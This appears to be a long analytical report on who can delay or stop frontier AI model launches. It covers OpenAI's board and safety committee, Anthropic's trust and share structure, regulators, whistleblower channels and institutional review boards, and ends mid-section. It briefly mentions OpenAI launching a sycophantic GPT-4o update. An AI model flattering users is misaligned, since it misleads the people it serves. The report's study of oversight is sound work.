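To keep Altman out, the board needed the cooperation of people it did not control. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them also stood to profit from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after four days, and only one of the four directors who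 had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) takes the episode as a sign that oversight of AI companies may be weaker than it looks.

The directors had no successor the staff would accept, and they told the public little about what Altman had done. They also had little to gain from winning, because a charity that controlled an AI company with no staff could not have done much for its mission.

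The crisis at OpenAI was a poor test of a launch veto. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. An order to hold back one model for three weeks would threaten fewer jobs and fortunes, and directors could explain it more easily. But if a chief executive defied that order, the board's last resort would again be dismissal, and everyone at OpenAI knows that the previous dismissal failed.

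### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's first safety framework, published less than four weeks after Altman's return, already gave the board the power to reverse a decision. Version 2 keeps that power but adds little detail. The board may "reverse a decision" by the company's leadership "where necessary", but the framework sets no deadline or required majority and does not describe what would make a reversal necessary.

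The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) handles most of the board's safety work. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member, so he helped oversee his own launch decisions. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent committee without him. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

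OpenAI stated at the time that management would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until management had addressed its concerns. A power to delay is more useful than a power to reverse a decision, because it depends on the committee hearing about a model before the public gets it.

Version 2 of the framework, which came seven months later, does not guarantee that. According to OpenAI, the SSC "will be given visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership. But leadership does not have to wait for the committee's approval, so if the SSC has not acted by the launch date, the model goes out. To stop a launch, the committee must know the date, ask for the right papers and reach a view in time.

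It is not publicly known whether the SSC has ever stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until certain safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. In its account of the Astra launch, OpenAI credits the SAG and leadership and does not describe a decision by the SSC.

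Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell a committee that had delayed two models from one that had approved everything. Confidentiality may make managers more candid with the committee, but OpenAI could publish the number of releases the SSC had delayed without naming the models.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The committee's strongest power comes from a legal settlement. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. In October they agreed not to oppose it, in return for commitments from OpenAI.

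Stokel-Walker reports that under the memorandum with California, the SSC can require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore block a launch even if the SAG and Altman both conclude that the safeguards are good enough, and it does not have to show that they misapplied the framework. No other body at OpenAI has a published power so close to a veto.

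The SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that can appoint and remove every director of the company that sells the models. Delaware also obtained a promise that on safety and security the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who votes to delay a model on safety grounds can therefore cite this promise if investors complain about lost revenue.

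The charity and the company are not fully separate. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation owns 26% of the company, so its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's sales. Ellen Aprill, a charity law expert, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

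OpenAI has made two exceptions that reduce this problem. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, but he may observe meetings of the company's board and see the safety information it receives. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Both can hear what managers tell the company's directors without being responsible for the company's profits.

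The settlement created the SSC and let its members decide whether to refuse a launch. It did not give the attorneys general the power to approve models themselves. They could presumably go to court to enforce the undertakings if OpenAI ignored an SSC order, but they would have much less to enforce if the SSC never gave one.

### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exercises its power mainly by appointing directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people who have no financial stake in the company and can select and remove some of its directors. Under the original plan, the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four.

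Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how the trust operates. They helped design it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they are well informed but not neutral. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect Anthropic's directors. Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

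Anthropic's trust exists to pursue a purpose, unlike ordinary trusts, which benefit particular people. Its trustees must use their powers to make sure that the company combines profit with the responsible development of AI. Stokel-Walker reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the choice of five people for this task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

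According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees in late October were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. None of the trustees is known mainly for AI safety research, which helps to explain why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

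Anthropic (2026) called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced that the trustees had appointed Bernanke. The check is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's stock market filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The one exception in the company's safety policy is that the trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

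Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The claim about stopping decisions is right if it refers to the exception, or to what the trust's directors can do once they hold a majority. The trustees do not vote on each new version of Claude.

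To stop an ordinary launch on Monday, the trustees would first have to persuade the directors they had appointed, who could outvote the other three and instruct Amodei to wait. This could take an afternoon. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and hope that the new ones agreed, but that would probably take weeks, and the model would already be in use.

Even the first route depends on the trust filling its board seats. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the four had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. This left the board in early October with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If the two groups had split over a launch, Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

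The trustees could have closed that gap by making an appointment, so it reflects their slowness more than a flaw in the rules. They have used their power at other times, for example to appoint Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. There is no public record of them removing a director, or of their directors stopping a release.

### Changing the trust's powers

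A trust that can overrule managers is of limited use if the managers' allies can abolish it. Morley and fellow lawyers described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders can agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one before the trust gained the right to choose a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a "failsafe" against the trustees and wrote that the required majority would grow over time.

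Critics worried about the last route. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published how large a majority was required. If two or three large investors could form that majority, the trustees would have to consider their wishes before every appointment.

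The critics also suspected a second loophole because the company and some long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* largely drops that objection because the provision is reportedly normal in Delaware and applies only when trustees break the rules. The objection about the stockholder majority remains.

loops later found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, that lets stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. A voting agreement between the trust and other parties, also unpublished, might limit whom the trustees can appoint.

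### The trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the listing changed who holds the votes outside the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps the right to elect and remove a majority of directors but has no vote on other shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters. The share also lets the founders elect the remaining directors.

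The people who bought shares in the offering have little say because their Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many Anthropic issues. Their votes count for more if most of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F share then follows the split among Class A holders. This arrangement limits a fund manager's power to push for the release of a delayed model before the end of the quarter, but it also limits shareholders' power to stop founders who want to release a model too early.

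Lichtenberg explains that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust should therefore gain power as the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. If the trust's stock passed to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

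For now, the founders have a lot of leverage over the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters, so overruling the trust presumably means changing its powers rather than settling a dispute over a particular model. If this reading is right, Anthropic has written into its rules something like the alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Many employees joined because they care about safety and might side with the trustees, but they also own shares, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money.

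Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board. She also sits on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Stock exchange rules would normally reserve seats on that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because an independent trust controls most board seats.

Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills, but Anthropic's safety policy does not require the committee to approve a launch. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the offering documents for management to defer to the board on such decisions. The full board could still step in, since it supervises management, but someone would have to alert it to the launch.

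### What directors and trustees can find out

The best argument for these bodies is that they can change decisions without issuing an order, which a count of vetoes would miss. A chief executive who expects hard questions from Kolter or Shah has a reason to fix a weak safeguard before the meeting. Both bodies can demand information, and neither has to prove misconduct before acting. Trustees with no equity are also freer to make decisions that investors dislike.

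But it depends on managers expecting the questions, and directors can ask only about what they know. Helen Toner could check Altman's claim about the GPT-4 approvals by asking for documents, but directors could not have requested any about the test in India before they heard of it.

Anthropic's trustees have better formal access to information. They can request anything reasonably suited to their purpose, although the company may refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also warn them before certain major steps. The examples in loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and selling most of the company's shares, neither of which is an ordinary launch. Anthropic also promises to brief the trust regularly on model training, test results and safeguards.

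Managers still write the briefings for the trustees, who serve part-time. Bernanke can't be expected to notice that a cybersecurity test was too easy. The trustees' right to request an outside review of a Risk Report may therefore be their most valuable power for this purpose, because it gives them technical advice from people who do not work for Amodei, even if it comes after the decision.

The trustees also have a public commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). If they thought management had kept something from them, they could presumably say so there, and investors would notice.

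The SSC has more power over a single launch because it can halt a model directly, while Anthropic's trust has more power over time because it chooses most of the directors. Major models can launch without either body's approval. Requiring that approval would do more than any new right to information, because managers would have to explain the model to get it approved.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

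The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

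The Commission would normally reach that point in stages. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through an interface or even its source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open talks with the developer and make any resulting commitments by the developer legally binding. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk (one serious enough to affect the whole Union) only after an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern.

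The EU AI Act's duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. OpenAI released Astra a month later and did not need permission under the Act. OpenAI has signed the Commission's code of practice, which asks developers to submit a safety report at about the time they release a model. Officials could therefore have studied Astra's safeguards early, but they almost certainly would not have finished a full evaluation before the launch.

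The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any general-purpose model in its first four months with these powers, but that is too short a period to tell whether it is reluctant to use them. Withdrawing a model would do little if its weights were already public.

European privacy regulators have already shown that they can halt or delay an AI service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data. That June, Google postponed the launch of Bard in the European Union after Ireland's regulator complained that it had not received the necessary privacy documents. Google launched Bard there a month later.

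In the Irish case, the regulator delayed a launch without formally banning it. Google knew it would have to deal with the same officials for years and that they could fine it. Neither dispute concerned catastrophic risk, and both regulators relied on privacy law they had been enforcing since 2018. The Commission's new staff have not yet shown that they can judge a cyber safeguard as confidently.

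China goes further by requiring approval in advance. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone that month only after receiving clearance. The rules mainly cover what chatbots tell the public, so clearance is weak evidence that a model is safe as Western safety frameworks define it.

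### What American authorities can do

The US federal government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, examines new models for dangerous abilities. Its predecessor signed the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements give government testers access to models before release but no veto, so if the centre found a serious flaw, the company would still decide what to do about it.

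The White House has considered making this access compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported on 2 June that President Trump had still not issued an executive order that could require companies to share new models with regulators before release. A sharing requirement like the one Axios described would give officials time to object, but they would need a further power to delay a release.

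No federal agency appears to have a general veto over frontier releases. Amodei called for a government veto at the end of November, and he would have had little reason to do so if the federal government already had one.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not let the state stop a model launch. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a company that launches a model in breach of its own framework could face a penalty. For a company of Anthropic's size, $1 million is a very small part of what a frontier model earns.

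The government can still apply pressure without a formal veto. It is a large customer, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was unresolved when Axios wrote about it in June. A company might agree to delay a model because it wanted a contract or feared a stricter law, and the public might never learn of the request. The companies did not mention government pressure when they explained the main delays of 2026. OpenAI attributed the slower release of Astra to its safety framework and the need for stronger controls, and Anthropic presented its November pause as its own choice.

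## How staff objections travel upward and what labs record

Directors, trustees and regulators can act only on what they know, and staff are often the first to notice a problem. OpenAI's directors, for instance, learned of Microsoft's test in India from an employee. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish rules for staff who want to object, but neither company's rules pause a launch while someone examines the complaint.

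### Raising an objection at OpenAI

Suppose an OpenAI engineer believes that a model due out next week breaches the Preparedness Framework because its safeguards were not tested enough. Under version 2 of the framework, any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. If the SAG recommended more testing and the launch is still scheduled, the engineer has good reason to suspect that leadership overrode it. But the framework sets no deadline for supplying the summary and does not entitle staff to see leadership's decision.

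How an objection is handled depends on how the engineer describes the problem. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". It counts intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, so the same launch could fit both categories.

A misconduct report normally leads to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers documents and interviews the people involved. It normally updates the employee within 30 days, and it may tell the Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

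Safety concerns get a looser review. OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise them in ordinary discussion first. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance consults subject experts and may take the matter to senior leadership, the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It may also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision the appropriate people are already handling. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

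The review is meant only to determine whether "the right decision makers" are acting on sufficient information. Under version 2, the chief executive is the right decision-maker even when rejecting the SAG's advice, so Compliance could answer a complaint about an override by finding that the process was followed. The engineer would have a stronger complaint if they could show that a test result never reached the chief executive. The review is worth having because missing information causes bad decisions, but it offers little to someone who thinks a well-informed chief executive made the wrong choice.

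The escalation path has a similar weakness. Senior leadership may have rejected the advice, and the SAG may have given it. Only the SSC ranks above both, and Compliance decides whether to tell the SSC about the complaint.

The newer policy is also in some tension with version 2, in which OpenAI promised to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance with the framework. An employee could reasonably cite that promise to ask for a proper investigation, although OpenAI could refuse by saying that one wasn't appropriate.

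AIWI, an organisation that reviews whistleblowing policies, welcomed the central role of OpenAI's Compliance team because it had worried about conflicts of interest when the legal team was heavily involved. It also welcomed the separate category for AI safety, but found it unclear whether the experts Compliance consults work for OpenAI.

### Raising an objection at Anthropic

Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must give them a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and an executive outside the RSO's chain of command. Staff could sensibly report a missed test to the RSO, but the executive is a better choice if the concern is a launch that the RSO approved.

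If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This rule may not cover every disputed approval. Anthropic could argue that approving a launch on thin evidence is a judgement the RSO is entitled to make, and the RSO also interprets the policy. The employee has the better argument, because approving launches is one of the RSO's listed duties and doing it badly is a matter of conduct. Version 3.4 has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the decision on Risk Reports.

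Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and may then tell the public. Quarterly updates could alert directors to a pattern, such as repeated complaints about rushed testing, but they are too slow to help with a launch planned for next week.

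The channel covers breaches of the policy, which are only some of the safety concerns an employee might have. The policy now lets the company accept a significant risk for the sake of greater benefits, so an employee who considers a launch reckless may have no breach to report unless they can point to a missing approval or analysis. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is broader and includes inadequate safeguards.

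Anthropic sets out the details in a separate reporting policy, which it first published in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic released a revised version internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. The revision added more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route should help staff who are unsure how to read the policy and don't want to accuse anyone.

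Staff also need to know enough to object. Anthropic shares each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. Until July 2026, its policy required it to share the unredacted report with everyone who had regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the rule because it was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive.

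Two hundred informed readers are still a useful check. They get more than the summary that OpenAI's staff can request, so they can compare the full report with the public one and object if the public version omits something important. But they have a right only to the final report, which the chief executive and the RSO have already approved. Anthropic also seeks internal comments on the draft, but version 3.4 does not specify how many people it must ask.

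Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee whose objection was overruled can therefore leave and describe the disagreement, within the limits of confidentiality.

### Whether a complaint delays the launch

At both companies, the model goes out on schedule unless someone with authority over the launch decides to wait. A complaint made through the published channels can reach such a person, but it doesn't delay the launch by itself. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on Tuesday 1 September 2026 and released the model on Thursday. If an employee had reported misconduct that Tuesday, OpenAI could have waited until launch day to acknowledge the report and still met its target for doing so.

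OpenAI expects its teams to pause a training run if an automated monitor raises an alert that they haven't resolved, but a launch can go ahead while an employee's complaint is still unresolved.

Companies have reason to resist an automatic pause because one mistaken or resentful employee could repeatedly delay a product, and anonymity would make this harder to prevent. They could avoid most of this problem by pausing a launch only when a report alleges that a specific required step is missing, such as the RSO's approval or the SAG's review, which someone could check within an hour.

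Elsewhere, outsiders often cannot read the rules. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, while xAI said it had an unpublished one.

### What the labs write down

OpenAI says it will document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Version 2 does not expressly require a record of what leadership decided in response. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap by committing OpenAI to write a justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by the SAG's recommendations, and to list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. After the launch, this list could help an objector who can show that one of the conditions has been met.

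Someone who had both the SAG's record that the safeguards were insufficient and leadership's justification for accepting the risk could work out that leadership had overridden the SAG. But no published rule requires leadership to answer the SAG's objection, so leadership could ignore it in the justification. No rule protects a minority inside the SAG either. Because the chair makes the group's final decisions, its record might not show that most members had disagreed.

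Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the set of staff comments sent to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with each Risk Report. The chief executive and the RSO do not have to reply to the comments, and version 3.4 does not require a record of any disagreement between the two.

| | Recommendation | Final decision | Reasons | Dissent | Who may read the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with the SAG's reasoning | No express rule, but a written justification for accepting risk | Yes | No rule | Staff, in summary on request; the SSC, which can demand reports; the public, in redacted form for major launches |
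| Anthropic | No formal recommendation; staff comment on Risk Reports | Yes, for Risk Reports | Yes, in the Risk Report | Only as staff comments | The board and trust, including comments; at least 200 staff, the full report; the public, a redacted report |
| Google DeepMind | No rule | No rule on recording it | Residual risk assessment, and a safety case at a critical capability level | No rule | The governance function; other readers not stated |
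| Meta | Yes, an account of the process behind it | Yes | Yes | No rule | The public, with redactions |
| Microsoft | Yes, if it favours deployment | No rule on recording it | The case for deployment | No rule | The Executive Officers; other readers not stated |

None of these five labs has a published rule requiring a decision-maker to record who objected to a launch and why it went ahead anyway. By contrast, ethics boards keep minutes, and NASA has a procedure for written dissent.

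### Overrides that labs have made public

The Astra system card discloses no override or minority view, but it also omits the SAG's recommendation. Other system cards and risk reports from 2025 and 2026 may be more open, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules do not require them to be. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it can keep that promise by giving only the reasons in favour.

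OpenAI came closest to admitting an override in May 2025, when it acknowledged launching the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. It did so only after the update had failed in public. A company has much less reason to describe an overruled objection when the launch goes well.

Anthropic has disclosed breaches of its own rules. Its October 2024 review found that staff had run one round of tests late, replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, left basic techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one field to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk and did not report any internal disagreement.

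### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (IAPP, *The new frontier*), and the law took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to METR (2026). Under *SB 53*, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance that implements it. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

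The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exception gives internal records some legal weight. If a company announced that its safeguards met its framework after its reviewers had written that they did not, the state could use the reviewers' document to argue that the announcement was unreasonable. Having written down good reasons for disagreeing would strengthen the chief executive's position.

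A launch could breach a company's best-known safety policy without breaking the law, so an employee would need to check which framework it had breached. OpenAI's framework for California's SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company says its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it lets those who win a retaliation case recover their legal fees. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. At least once a quarter, they must also share the disclosures with their officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. OpenAI's directors should therefore see such a complaint eventually,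 even if Compliance chooses not to escalate it, but the law does not pause the launch in the meantime.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Legislators removed contractors, for example. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against contractors and interns too, but an employer's promise is weaker than a statutory right.

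Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. It is unclear whether California has penalised anyone so far. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still treated the state as just beginning implementation, with basic choices to make about how detailed the frameworks should be. By then, Pho (2026) had already reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, considered this a mistake.

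### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The amendment brought the act much closer to SB 53, so developers will probably have similar duties to publish their governance arrangements and describe them truthfully.

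The two laws differ more in enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations in New York, where regulators can also write detailed rules. Those rules could conceivably specify what a company must record when it rejects safety advice. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so a New York employee would have to rely on other laws or company policy.

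A third law, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect on the same day as New York's. It provides for confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection, and it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits may improve record-keeping more than the reporting channels do, because a company has a reason to record how it approved a model if it expects an auditor to ask.

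### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, the main rules on records are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to assign clear responsibility for overseeing and managing systemic risks. They also agree to send the European Commission a report on each covered model that explains why its risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed. An honest description of that decision would have to mention a serious override, but it would go to the Commission rather than the public.

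Meta declined to sign, and METR notes that non-signatories must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties since August 2026.

OpenAI has assigned its European responsibilities to a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not explain what those directors can do if they disagree with a launch.

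Staff in the EU can also go to the press in some cases. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* acknowledges that European law may protect employees who do so, for example if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if they have reported a problem and nobody has taken appropriate action within the legal time limit. An engineer in Dublin who reasonably believed that an imminent launch would be catastrophic might therefore be legally protected if they told a journalist beforehand.

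## Institutional review boards: a veto that the institution cannot override

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that decides whether research on human subjects can go ahead. Most American boards belong to universities, and others to hospitals, government agencies or private companies. If a board does not approve a study, the university or hospital that wants to run it cannot lawfully approve it instead. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

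*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the system to a scandal at Tuskegee, where the US Public Health Service began studying syphilis in Black men in 1932. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until a news report exposed the study in 1972. In 1974, Congress required institutions seeking federal health grants for research on people to set up review boards.

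Two similar sets of federal rules now govern the boards. The Common Rule covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds, and 19 other departments and agencies follow some version of it. The revised text in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) is still the basis of the current regulation, which the eCFR, the government's online code, publishes as *Protection of Human Subjects*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for trials of the drugs, devices and other products it regulates. The eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* gives those rules as they stood in June 2026.

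### A disputed study

Suppose a surgeon at a teaching hospital wants to test a new implant meant to speed healing after an operation. A federal grant pays for the trial, so both sets of rules apply. The hospital's director wants the trial to start next month, but some of the nine members of the hospital's review board think the animal tests were too limited.

A board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science and one mainly outside it, and at least one must have no connection to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest, such as a paid consultant to the maker of an implant under review, can answer the board's questions but cannot otherwise take part in the review. The board can also invite outside experts, who have no vote.

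The full board can act only if a majority of its members are present, including at least one non-scientist. The outside member does not have to attend. A study needs approval from a majority of the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. With seven members present, the implant study needs four votes, so it fails if three members vote in favour, two vote against and two abstain. A tied vote also fails, and the rules need no tie-breaker because a study cannot start without approval.

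The board must find, among other things, that the study minimises the risks to its subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. Like OpenAI's test for safeguards, this leaves plenty of room for judgement. The board can also require changes as a condition of approval. It might limit the surgeon to ten patients at first, or ask for another animal study before the trial begins.

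If the board refuses, it must give the surgeon and the hospital its reasons in writing and let the surgeon respond, in person or in writing. But the response goes back to the same board, and neither set of rules provides a general right of appeal to anyone else.

The chair, or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair, can approve low-risk studies and minor changes to approved studies without a board meeting. A reviewer who wants to refuse approval must send the matter to the full board. This prevents a single hostile reviewer from rejecting a study, but a single lenient one can still approve a study that colleagues would have questioned. The board must tell all its members about these approvals, so a colleague can notice a mistake afterwards.

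### Officials can refuse but not approve

The veto comes from section 46.112 of the Common Rule, which the FDA's rules repeat. Officials of the institution may still review and reject a study that a board has approved, but they may not approve research that "has not been approved by an IRB".

The hospital's director could therefore cancel the implant trial even after a unanimous vote in its favour, perhaps because of its cost or the risk of lawsuits, but could not start it after a vote against. Delay by the board also blocks a study, because the study cannot start until the board approves it. OpenAI's ban on a "filibuster" by its advisers, by contrast, prevents them from blocking a launch through delay.

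The board keeps some control after a study begins. Researchers need its approval to change the study, except to remove an immediate hazard to subjects. The board must review riskier studies at least once a year. It can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

The government can waive the requirement for board review, but the hospital cannot. The FDA may do so at a sponsor's request, and heads of federal departments may waive parts of the Common Rule, normally with public notice and a justification. In a life-threatening emergency with no standard treatment and no time to consult the board, a doctor may use an experimental product and report it within five working days.

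A hospital director could not overturn the board's vote on the implant but might be able to replace some of its members before the next vote. Neither set of rules specifies who appoints members, and neither protects them from dismissal. The FDA defines a board as a group that an institution formally designates. Replacing one official, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be easier than replacing a majority of a board whose membership list federal inspectors can read.

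Researchers can also go ahead without asking, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board. HHS lists letters from 2013 to 2020 in which it told four universities that research had been conducted without the required board review or approval. Legal penalties give companies a reason not to skip review. The FDA may refuse to consider data from an unapproved trial, so the implant's maker could pay for the whole study and be unable to use the results to bring its product to market.

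### What the minutes must show

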